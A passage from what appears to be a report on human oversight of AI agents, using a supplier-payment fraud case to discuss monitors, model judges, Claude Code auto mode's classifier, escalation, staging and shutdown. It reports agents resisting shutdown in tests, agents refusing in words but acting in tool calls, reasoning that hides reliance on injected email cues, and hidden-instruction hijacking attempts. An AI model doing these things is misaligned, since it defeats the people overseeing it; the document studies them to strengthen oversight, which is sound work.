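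Their measures of data exposure and tool use also never go down during a run. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) shows why this could be a problem for an agent that works all day. Modgil's software gave coding agents a modelled frustration score, with triggers that fired when the score passed a threshold. Across five runs, these triggers fired on 39–83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to agents that didn't recover from setbacks, but later found that the software had no way to register recovery. The correction doesn't change the firing rates. A score that can only rise eventually sets off the alarm all the time, so a monitor for the payment agent should start a new score for each supplier or task.

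But resetting the score for each task would hide the month-long drift in what evidence the agent accepts, because each change of bank details is a separate task. SafetyDrift's runs lasted only 2 to 25 steps, so they don't test this. If someone had written down the original standard of a signed letter, a judge could detect this drift by comparing every change with it, and would flag the first scanned letter. If the judge instead compared each change with the previous week's, its own standard would drift along with the agent's.

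*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" in another sense, to describe agents that refuse a malicious request in words but begin carrying it out in later steps. A monitor that checked only the agent's text would record a refusal, so monitors need to check the tool calls as well.

### Predicting when people want to step in

People don't always agree on when to interrupt an agent. Modgil asked three annotators to review a 56-action run of a coding agent and mark where it should have paused, reconsidered or clarified something. They flagged eight, six and 15 actions, but all three never flagged the same one. Their agreement on which actions needed an intervention was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

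The annotators might have agreed even less if Modgil hadn't had one of them start again with clearer instructions. That person's first attempt, which Modgil discarded, had marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil also tried using models as judges. The smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, never flagged anything, and the larger models matched the main annotator poorly. That isn't strong evidence against the judges, since the other annotators didn't match the main annotator well either.

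One run and three annotators are a very small basis for a general conclusion. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so no harm occurred that could show when someone should have stepped in. People would probably agree more about the supplier case, where someone has to intervene before the bank sends the money.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Duke, instead tried to predict what each user would do. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, they had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent, which produced 400 trajectories. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to deal with web pages the agent couldn't handle. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups.

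| Group | How they intervened |
|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely and late, usually finishing the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, taking turns with the agent |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier, then handing control back |

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. Training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4–63.4% relative to the untrained models' accuracy, and people who used agents with these predictions rated them 36.8% more useful. The four groups are tentative because they come from only 20 people and the researchers set the number of groups themselves.

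For the payment agent, such a model has the same weakness as any system that learns from past approvals. If a clerk approves every change of bank details, the model learns to stop asking her about them. It is better suited to deciding when to ask about a preference than to protecting payments.

### The argument against relying on model judges

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's judgement can't replace a person's own statement of what they want. They give five reasons:

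- **Requests are imprecise.** "Fix this bug" doesn't say which changes are acceptable, and "read the file and follow its instructions" can authorise whatever an attacker has put in the file.
- **Some information is missing.** Even a perfect model can't know about a limit the user never mentioned.
- **Judges can be attacked.** Text that deceives the agent may deceive the judge too.
- **Direct statements avoid guesswork.** If a user allows an agent to read only one folder, software can check this without interpreting anything.
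- **Companies rely on people.** Every one of the 21 production systems in their survey used human approval, scope limits or written policies.

They argue that missing information and attacks on the judge will remain problems even as models improve. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants didn't mention a preference until they saw the agent going against it, which supports the point about missing information.

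The last reason rests on their count of deployed systems in April 2026.

| Mechanism | Systems using it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as files, tools and networks | 16 |
| Approval while the agent runs | 15 |
| Written policies | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | 0 |
| Checking actions against the user's intent | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call the last mechanism intent anchoring. It uses the user's ordinary request as the standard for judging actions and requires no extra security work from the user. They conclude that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

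### Claude Code's auto mode

The zero for intent checking is doubtful. In auto mode, Claude Code has a model review many of the actions that it would otherwise ask the user to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. The harness allows reads, other safe tools and edits inside the project folder without consulting the model.
2. It sends most other calls to a classifier, together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations and the results of its tools.
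3. The classifier makes a quick decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it would block the call, it considers the same material again with more careful reasoning.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there.

The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with the task. "Clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise a mass deletion. This test closely fits Wang and colleagues' definition of intent anchoring. Anthropic's account of the classifier, earlier titled *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), is dated 25 March, before the survey's April cut-off.

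Someone might still have counted zero because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview. The classifier also applies more than 20 standard rules about what to block, so it could count as a written policy, the category in which Wang and colleagues put CrewAI's model judge. But the argument from industry practice no longer holds. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in it. Automated runs and a configuration for health data still started in manual mode.

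Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern about imprecise requests. If the clerk says "get the supplier records up to date before the payment run", a judge could make the same mistake about the new bank details.

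People may be worse than automated checks at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one permission request replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, they had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

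Anthropic also had an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, test whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

An independent test had much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of 111 authorised ones. The tasks were designed to put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions of the types that the classifier reviews.

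These results can be consistent with Anthropic's. A command to delete a database looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but an edit to the wrong record looks like any other edit. The supplier fraud is more like the wrong edit, so the 89% for clearly dangerous commands is probably too high an estimate for the payment agent.

Auto mode partly addresses the worry about attacks on judges, because the classifier doesn't read the web pages and files that might contain hidden instructions. But this also means it often can't tell where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. This limitation matters in the supplier case, where the judgment depends on the origin of the account number.

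The evidence supports Wang and colleagues' view that a person has to supply the intent. This doesn't mean a person has to compare each action with that intent, since the testers were bad at this.

### Where a person enters

A person can write the intent, receive flags or edit a plan. When writing the intent, the clerk can prevent many mistakes with one sentence. If the task record contains her sentence about unconfirmed bank details, the judge no longer has to decide whether an email is good evidence. The company can also turn that sentence into the `unconfirmed_account` rule, so that the payments don't depend on the judge.

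The clerk receives the flags, so she has to deal with false alarms. If a monitor like SafetyDrift checked 50 payment tasks a day and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the legitimate ones, she would get about six false alarms a day, or 130 in a month with one real fraud. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the agent's 300 daily edits and payments would produce about 26 a month. Both rates come from other kinds of work, so the company would have to measure its own. Like an approval request, a flag should include the original evidence, along with the relevant part of the task record.

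As editor, the clerk can change the plan before the agent acts. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This difference doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans, because users probably reject some plans when they prefer another approach, and most individual requests are harmless. But a plan is a natural place for the clerk to add a limit. The agent should bring the plan back to her when new information would change an important value, such as an account number.

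All three roles depend on knowing which instructions came from a person. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it were a user's request, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the work when it is delegated. The payment agent needs similar protection. If it could add "supplier has new bank details" to its own task record after reading the email, the judge would compare the fraudulent payments with the fraudster's instructions and find a match.

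## What semantic-level intervention needs

Suppose a monitor flags the supplier's new bank details at 10:05 on a Friday, five minutes after the agent changed them. The company still has to hold the £24,000 payment, find out where the new account number came from, reach someone who can judge whether it is legitimate, and let that person change the agent's plan without losing the rest of the morning's work.

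This takes seven pieces of infrastructure, most of which also serve approval checkpoints and policy layers.

| Piece | Does an approval checkpoint need it? | Does a policy layer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area, where effects wait before release | Useful for approving payments in batches | Yes, for rules that hold an action |
| Trace of each action, its stated reason and its sources | Yes, as evidence for the reviewer | Only the tool results, for rules that need memory |
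| Record of which agent delegated what to which | If agents delegate | If agents delegate |
| Escalation channel with named people and time limits | Yes | For rules that ask a person |
| View for understanding and editing the plan | For approving whole plans | No |
| Task record that people can amend | Useful for showing what the user asked for | No, the rules take its place |
| Saved state, so that work can pause and resume | Yes, unless someone answers at once | For rules that ask a person |

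A company with good approval checkpoints has therefore already built much of this. It mainly needs to add the task record and a way to edit plans.

### Holding the payments

A staging area is a program between the agent's tools and the outside world that keeps each request for a while before sending it. The payment agent's staging area might keep every payment for an hour. It would store each payment exactly as the bank will receive it, along with the invoice, the task and a status of waiting, held, released or cancelled.

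The flag at 10:05 changes the five payments from waiting to held, and they stay in the staging area until somebody decides what to do with them. The clerk is therefore in time when she opens her alert at 10:25, whereas she was ten minutes late when payments went straight to the bank. Without a staging area, the company has to detect every problem and cancel the payments before the bank's deadline.

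The main drawback of staging is delay. An hour rarely matters for an invoice, but if at 11:30 the agent prepares a payment due by noon, someone has to release it early. Staging also works badly when the agent needs the result of an action straight away. If the agent emails a supplier a question, holding the email for an hour also delays the answer.

While a payment is held, the invoice still looks open, so the agent may also try to pay it again. The payment tool should report that the first payment is waiting for release and refuse another one for the same invoice. Only the staging program should have the bank credentials, because otherwise the agent could bypass it and pay directly.

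### Tracing the change to its source

The clerk now knows that the account number changed, but not why. A trace is a log that links each action to the agent's stated reason and to the data behind it. The entry for this edit might look like this.

```
10:00  Action   Change account number from ...4417 to ...9026
       Task     Version 1 of the task record
       Reason   "Supplier has notified us of new bank details"
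       Source   ...9026 first appears in an email received at 9:50
       Checks   Sender not verified, no phone confirmation on file
```

The harness can fill in the source without asking the model, by searching the results of the agent's earlier tool calls for the new account number and recording where it first appears. This works for values the agent copies unchanged. It won't find the origin of a total the agent calculated or a claim it paraphrased, so the trace should mark those sources as unknown.

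Without the trace, the clerk would have to search the mailbox herself while the supplier waits to be paid. Storing the trace costs little, since the agent's 2,000 daily calls, at 20 kilobytes each, take up about 40 megabytes a day. Protecting it costs more because it contains copies of suppliers' emails and account numbers.

### How far to trust a stated reason

The reason in the trace comes from the model, so it is weaker evidence than the source. Two recent experiments help show how much weaker.

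*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used a poker experiment to separate whether agents do what they say from whether their decisions follow from their reasoning. The agents nearly always did what they said. When they had to put their decision in a labelled field, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it only 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner only 1.4%.

The decisions followed the reasoning less closely. Haiku would estimate its chances, correctly state the rule for when to raise, and then call when the rule required a raise. These slips accounted for about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of Haiku's slips were overly cautious, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

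In the experiment, software that extracted the decision from free text reported a 22–26% mismatch between words and actions, largely because it picked the wrong phrase. The payment agent's trace should therefore record the intended action in a fixed field, separate from the explanation.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the supplier case than poker, which doesn't show what happens when outside information influences an agent. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's views. The cue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

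The researchers then looked at answers that followed the cue and checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to do so. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded it less often when the cue was in raw material than when it was in a summary. For most of the models, the decision was recorded least often when the material was both raw and delivered by a tool, as a fraudulent email is when the agent reads it through its mail tool.

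Prompts didn't reliably fix this. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and users in seven of the 15, sometimes only because the models did worse on user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. In a separate test of two monitoring models, reading the reasoning detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's message.

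These were opinions rather than payment instructions, and another AI model judged what the reasoning contained. A second judge found the same pattern but gave different absolute rates. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to a payment agent, but the direction was the same in every model, and other work is consistent with this. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) reviews evidence that agents' plans and reasons for using tools may be justifications after the fact. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a finding that when models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

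An agent's statement "I am changing the account number" is good evidence of what it will do next, but the reason it gives, "because the supplier has notified us", needs checking. Even a statement of what the agent has done needs to be checked against the log. For this reason, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which covers AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, measures their behaviour from tool calls.

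Stated reasons are still useful for raising an alarm. *Mind the GAP* looks for cases in which an agent identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden call anyway. If the payment agent mentioned possible fraud in its reasoning just before it changed the account, the harness should hold the payments, but a harmless-looking reason should never be enough to release them.

### Recording who delegated what

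Suppose the payment agent reads the email, then tells a second agent to change the account number in the supplier's record. The second agent's log shows a clear instruction but not the email, so the edit looks authorised.

A delegation record stores which agent gave the instruction, which one received it, the exact wording, the permissions that went with it and the task it belonged to. The clerk can then follow the edit back from the second agent to the payment agent and from there to the email. When she changes the task, the harness can also use the record to find every agent still working from the old instructions. Without the record, she might correct the payment agent while the second agent keeps using the fraudulent number.

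Zhou and colleagues describe a general move in this direction, from free-form prompts to explicit, machine-readable contracts for delegation and permissions. To keep the record complete, every agent has to pass on the task's identifier with each instruction. Inside one company, the harness can refuse instructions without it. An outside supplier's agent may not use the same identifiers, so the record can end at the company's boundary.

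### Reaching someone who can decide

Developers often write the code for consulting a person separately for each agent. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving this code into one component that every agent can use, much as companies moved their data out of individual programs and into shared databases. The payment company might answer the design's four questions like this.

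| Question | The company's answer for changed bank details |
|---|---|
| When does a person step in? | When a change rests on an unverified message |
| Who decides? | The clerk, then the accounts manager, then the finance director |
| What can they do? | Approve, refuse, or edit the plan |
| Where does the request reach them? | In the accounts system, with a text message as an alert |

The agent sends the component its proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The component either decides automatically or finds the right person and sends them the request. The agent can check back periodically for an answer or give the component an address to send it to. Checking back is slower, but it works for an agent on a private network that outside programs can't reach.

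A shared component lets a company change an approval limit once for all its agents. Its weakness is that the agent starts the request and may supply the facts, so the component doesn't help if the fraudulent email has fooled the agent. The monitor should therefore be able to start a request too, and the component should get the facts from the company's own systems, which the design allows. Cheng and Cheng also suggest using repeated approvals to decide what is safe to automate, but approval fatigue makes this method unreliable. Their paper describes the design but does not report a trial of it.

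*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) puts an enforcement component in charge of escalation, so the agent can't opt out. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and it expires on 5 March 2027. The draft is still rough; one version lost several sections, including the rules on time limits, and the next had to restore them.

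The proposed process works roughly as follows:

1. When a rule, a threshold or the agent itself triggers an escalation, the component blocks further changes. The agent can still read information and make plans.
2. The component sends a request to the first person on an ordered list. Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds. If delivery fails, the component moves to the next person immediately.
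3. The person can approve the action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent to another action, end the session, or ask for more time. Someone can also authorise more resources if the agent has run short.
4. If time runs out, the usual next step is to notify the next person within 30 seconds.
5. If nobody on the list answers, the component suspends the work, unless the company chose in advance to end the session.

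In the supplier case, each person might have 30 minutes. The clerk receives the request at 10:05 and opens it at 10:25, ten minutes before it would have gone to the accounts manager.

Sato's draft also has the component check the policy layer after a person approves a request, and a refusal there overrides the approval. If the clerk approved the new account by mistake, a rule against paying unconfirmed accounts would still hold the payments. A company can let some requests be approved automatically when time runs out, but the draft forbids this for any type of action the company has marked as high-value. Companies should therefore mark payments to new accounts as high-value.

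To guard against approval fatigue, the component also scores how attentively each person seems to be answering. If the score is low and another warning sign appears, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, it stops accepting that person's approvals for 30 minutes by default. This could catch a reviewer who is clicking without reading, but it could also penalise one who has correctly approved three easy payments.

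Attackers can also use escalation to disrupt the company. Someone could halt the whole payment run by sending fake changes of bank details for 50 suppliers. The draft limits how often an agent can trigger some escalations. The company could also give each supplier a separate session, so that a fraudulent email holds up only that supplier's payments. The company still needs enough trained people on the list to cover holidays and sickness.

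The draft doesn't yet specify what the named people must do, so a list of names doesn't guarantee that anyone will review a request properly. It also doesn't settle whether another company must honour the first company's decision that an action needs human review, or how it would verify that someone had approved the action.

### Editing the plan

When the clerk opens the request, she should see the email, the five held payments, the task record and the agent's remaining steps on one screen. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests putting the consequence at the top: "£24,000 will go to an account that nobody has confirmed." As Sato's draft recommends, each option needs a plain description of what will happen and whether anyone can undo it, without language that pushes the reviewer towards an answer.

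She phones the supplier on the number already on file, but nobody in its accounts office will be back until Monday. She edits the plan instead of refusing the request, because if she refused, she would have to remember the invoices herself.

| The agent's plan | The clerk's plan |
|---|---|
| Use the new account number | Restore the old number and save the new one as unconfirmed |
| Release five payments to the new account | Cancel those five payments |
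| Mark the five invoices as paid | Leave the invoices open until she has spoken to the supplier |
| | Pay whatever is still due to the account the supplier confirms |

Current frameworks support part of this. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a guide to pausing agents in its LangGraph framework, shows how a reviewer can edit an agent's saved data or the details of a tool call before it runs. Developers can also define a form for the reviewer's answer, with fields such as an approval switch, a note and an amount. The software can reject an answer of the wrong type, such as a word in the amount field, but it can't detect a wrong account number.

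A good plan view takes more work to build than a form. Somebody has to decide how to describe each kind of action in terms the reviewer understands. The view also has to show what else an edit affects. If the clerk restored the old account number but left the five held payments alone, the payments would still go to the fraudster, because each contains its own copy of the new number.

### Amending the task record

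Her edited plan covers only these five payments, so she also amends the task record. Otherwise, if another fraudulent email arrived that afternoon about a different supplier, the agent would still be working from the instructions that let it make the first mistake.

```
TASK RECORD, version 2
Purpose    Pay approved invoices from existing suppliers when due.
           Correct errors in supplier records.
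Set by     Accounts manager
Added      Treat new bank details as unconfirmed until staff have
           phoned the supplier on a number already on file.
Added by   Finance clerk, Friday, 10:40
Applies to All suppliers
```

The last line matters because she could have limited the change to this supplier. Applying it to every supplier means about ten phone calls a day, so the company may want the accounts manager to agree to it.

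The record needs version numbers because some work will already be under way when the record changes. Each staged payment is labelled with the version the agent used to prepare it. When the clerk saves version 2, the harness can find all the waiting payments from version 1 and check them again. Agents also need to stop using the old version. In a similar check in Sato's draft, the enforcement component rejects an agent's statement of intent if it names a different mission from the one governing the session.

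The record has to be outside the conversation, and only people should be able to change it. It also needs an owner, because if people add a sentence after every incident, the record will eventually contain contradictions. If one instruction is to pay a supplier the same day and another is to wait for a phone call, the agent and its judge may resolve the conflict differently.

### Pausing until Monday

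The agent can work on other suppliers that Friday, but this supplier's task has to wait three days. The harness has to save the task and load it again later, because if it just kept a program open all weekend, a restart would lose the work.

LangGraph, which represents an agent's work as a series of steps called nodes, does this with a function called `interrupt()`:

1. The step calls the function with a question for the reviewer.
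2. The framework saves the current state, including the data the agent is working with and its place in the workflow.
3. The question goes to the program that started the agent, which shows it to a person. The agent can wait indefinitely.
4. When the person answers, the program restarts the agent with the same thread ID, an identifier for the saved task.
5. The answer becomes the result of the `interrupt()` call, and the work continues.

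For the supplier, the saved state should include the edited plan, the invoice numbers, the status of each staged payment and the version of the task record. The company should keep the thread ID with the task record, because starting the agent with a new ID gives it an empty state. The state also must be saved in a database or other permanent storage, because a copy in memory would be lost in the restart.

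Developers can choose how often to save an agent's state. LangChain's *Durability* lists three settings, which save before each new step starts, while the next step is running, or only when the run exits. According to LangChain, the last setting still saves when the agent pauses for a person. But a crash between pauses could lose the record of a payment the agent had already made. Saving before every step adds overhead but is probably worthwhile for an agent that handles money.

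Ordinary approval checkpoints need some of this machinery too. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a ready-made checkpoint for another agent framework. Each request has an ID to match it with its answer, and a system that doesn't keep its state between requests needs a session manager to save that state. The ready-made checkpoint handles simple approvals and refusals, but anything more complicated, such as the clerk's edited plan, needs custom code.

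### Preventing duplicate actions

When LangGraph resumes a task, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, including anything that came before the pause. If the step had emailed the supplier and then asked the clerk a question, the supplier would get a second email when the task resumed on Monday.

LangChain recommends putting actions after the pause or in a separate step, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, but adding a new payment to a list isn't, because repeating it creates a duplicate. Splitting steps takes extra work. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that having to split them feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

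An idempotency key can make a payment request safe to repeat, because this unique label lets the receiving system recognise a second copy. LangChain suggests using these keys or checking for an existing result before acting. If the company uses only the invoice number as the key, the payment system may reject Monday's correct payment as a repeat of the one the clerk cancelled on Friday. If the company generates a new key every time the step runs, the key won't prevent duplicates. A key such as "invoice 3081, attempt 2" would work, as long as the staging area allows a new attempt only after somebody has cancelled the previous one.

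Automatic retries make this more important. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, still in pre-release, adds retries and time limits to LangGraph agents. If the bank accepts a payment but its confirmation gets lost, a retry without a key could pay the supplier twice.

Rerunning a step can also attach the clerk's answer to the wrong question. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within the step. If the step asks about a bank change and then a payment, but asks in the opposite order after resuming, her answers will be swapped. If the model writes its proposal in the same step as the pause, it might propose a different payment on the rerun, and her "yes" would apply to a payment she had never seen. The proposal should therefore be saved in an earlier step, and the harness should check that the action it is about to run is the one she approved.

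The escalation channel also needs protection against duplicate answers. In Sato's draft, the component rejects and logs any answer to a request that has already been resolved, even if the answer is otherwise valid, so a delayed second copy of the clerk's approval can't restart the payment.

### Checking what changed during the wait

Preventing repeated operations can leave the agent with old information. LangChain's *Durable Execution* tells developers to wrap operations such as calls to outside services so that a resumed task reuses their saved results instead of running the operations again. This keeps a payment from being sent twice, but an agent that reuses Friday's invoice status on Monday could pay an invoice the supplier has since cancelled.

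The framework's guide to interrupts doesn't describe an automatic check for this, so the developer has to add one. Before the pause, the harness saves a list of the facts the plan depends on. When the agent resumes, a new step reads those facts again from the company's systems.

| Fact | Friday | Monday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account confirmed by the supplier | None | The old account | Pay to the old account |
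| Invoices still open | Five | Four, because the supplier has credited one | Prepare four payments |
| Task record | Version 2 | Version 2 | Keep the clerk's plan |

The supplier tells the clerk on Monday that it never changed its bank details. The agent then prepares four payments to the old account, for £19,200 instead of £24,000.

The harness shouldn't send every difference back to the clerk, because each pause would then produce several more requests. The credited invoice only removes a payment she had already agreed to, so the harness can make that change and log it. If the amount had gone up or the account number had changed again, the harness should get her approval before paying.

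Sato's draft includes one check of this kind. While a request is waiting, the enforcement component keeps checking whether the agent's overall mission is still active. If someone has suspended or abandoned the mission, the component ends the session and notifies anyone who received the request. This would help if the company had stopped using the supplier over the weekend, but it wouldn't detect that one invoice had been credited.

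The new payments also spend an hour in the staging area, so an invoice could still change during that time. The staging program should check the account, the amount and the invoice's status again as it releases each payment.

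## Stopping an agent that is already running

Sometimes every earlier control fails. The clerk approves the new bank details by mistake, the rule about unconfirmed accounts has a gap, or an engineer has connected the agent to the bank, bypassing the staging area. By the time anyone notices, some of the agent's instructions have reached other systems and it is still sending more. The company needs a procedure that people can follow quickly, and it needs to decide beforehand who may start it.

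### The order of the steps

A full shutdown has eight steps:

1. Pause the agent, or slow it down if nobody is sure that anything is wrong.
2. Block its outward actions, such as payments, emails and edits to shared records.
3. Revoke its credentials.
4. Pause any agents it started.
5. Find the instructions it has already sent, and cancel those still waiting.
6. Copy the evidence.
7. Reverse the effects, or compensate for the ones nobody can reverse.
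8. Decide whether to restart the agent, and with what permissions.

Slowing the agent causes little disruption, so a monitor can do it automatically at the first alert. The payment agent normally makes more than 80 calls in 20 minutes, but it would make only four if the alert limited it to one call every five minutes.

Pausing comes before blocking because an agent that is still running may respond to a refused payment by looking for another way to pay. A pause isn't enough by itself, since a call already in progress can still finish. No step should depend on the agent's cooperation, because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour that undermines control a major challenge for safety testing.

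Revoking credentials also works on a copy of the agent that the harness can't reach. The engineer has to find every credential, and there are usually more than people expect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to count programs' access keys, permissions granted through other accounts, and sessions that are already logged in. Changing a password may leave an open session working. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes limit the damage if the engineer misses one, as long as the agent can't renew them.

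The agent also needs a separate identity from the person who launched it, as a security executive recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If the payment agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, revoking its access also locks her out when she needs to cancel the payments.

The engineer should pause the main agent before the ones it started, because otherwise it could start replacements. The delegation record lists which agents to look for. Afterwards, someone has to confirm that they have all stopped. The standard to meet, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, is that the agent can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. The engineer can test access by trying the old credentials on a harmless request, and can look for new activity in the bank's and the mail server's own logs.

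The evidence should be copied before any repairs are made, because repairs overwrite it. Once the clerk restores the old account number, the supplier's record no longer shows the new one. The copy should include the trace, the fraudulent email, the agent's saved state and the list of waiting payments, and it should be kept in storage the agent can't write to.

This order changes when a commit point is close. If the bank is about to send the money, the clerk should go straight from blocking payments to cancelling those in the queue, and somebody else can deal with the credentials.

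### When an abrupt halt does more harm

Ending an agent's process usually erases whatever it holds in memory. For example, an agent moving supplier records to a new database in batches might unwisely delete each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If someone ends the process between those two steps, the batch may no longer exist anywhere. Letting the agent finish the batch first avoids this loss.

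Stopping machinery can hurt people. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, because the escalator stops immediately. A warehouse robot should put down its load before it loses power. IT Brew notes that halting a model that many services share can also disrupt critical services unrelated to the problem.

In a controlled halt, the agent gets a short time to reach a safe state, which the designer has to define in advance. For the payment agent, this might mean that no payment is waiting and the company's records match the bank's. The harness blocks new payments at once and gives the agent two minutes to finish its bookkeeping. At its normal pace, the agent can make about eight calls in that time, which is plenty if it has two invoices left to mark as paid. The harness then stops the agent whether or not it has finished.

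An agent shouldn't get those two minutes if it may be acting on a fraudster's instructions, or if it is deleting files or sending out customer data. In the supplier case, staff can complete the bookkeeping from the bank statement.

### Stopping the five payments

In this version of the supplier case, the company has no staging area. The five payments are in the bank's queue and will leave at 10:15. The clerk opens the alert at 10:07. The bank makes her cancel payments one at a time, and each cancellation takes two minutes. An engineer is also on call.

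| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:07 | The clerk presses the stop, which pauses the agent and blocks its payments and edits |
| 10:08 | She starts cancelling payments through her own bank login, while the engineer revokes the agent's credentials |
| 10:11 | The engineer pauses a second agent, which the payment agent had started to email suppliers |
| 10:12 | The engineer copies the evidence |
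| 10:14 | The bank confirms the third cancellation, which brings the total saved to £14,400 |
| 10:15 | The bank sends the other two payments, worth £9,600 |
| 10:16 | The clerk asks the bank to recall them |

If she had waited until 10:12 for the engineer to finish with the credentials and the second agent, she would have cancelled only one payment and £19,200 would have been sent. But if she had started cancelling payments before she paused the agent, it might have found the invoices open again and queued new payments.

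The company can't reverse the two payments by itself. The recall depends on the receiving bank and on whether the fraudster has already moved the money. The company still owes the genuine supplier the full £24,000, because none of the money went to the right account. If the bank recovers nothing, the company will have lost £9,600 once it has paid all five invoices properly.

The other repairs take less work but are easy to forget. The clerk restores the old account number, reopens any of the five invoices the agent marked as paid, and corrects any payment notices the second agent emailed. She should phone the supplier before paying again, because the email may have been genuine and the old account may have closed.

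The fraudster may have written about other suppliers too. The agent makes about 50 changes of bank details in a working week, so reviewing a week's worth at two minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes, plus phone calls about any that look wrong. The company should keep payments to those accounts on hold until someone has checked them.

### Deciding when to restart

Restarting the agent too early can repeat the damage. Before the accounts manager allows a restart, she should know what caused the incident, see that somebody has fixed the cause, and have records that agree with the bank's.

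It also matters which saved copy the agent is restarted from. The copy from 10:07 contains the fraudulent email and the agent's mistaken conclusion that the supplier has changed banks, so an agent restarted from it would begin with the same error. A copy from before 9:50, when the email arrived, avoids this. But the agent would have no memory of what happened between 9:50 and 10:07, so it should check the company's current records before it pays anything.

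A staged restart limits what can go wrong if the fix doesn't work. For the first week, the agent could read invoices and draft payments, and the clerk could release all 50 each day, which takes her an hour and 40 minutes. After that, the agent could pay confirmed accounts again. It would regain permission to change bank details last, if at all.

Perez describes a restart of this kind on a much larger scale. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked this method, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Perez observes that current legal provisions on stopping AI hardly cover this kind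 of conditional reopening.

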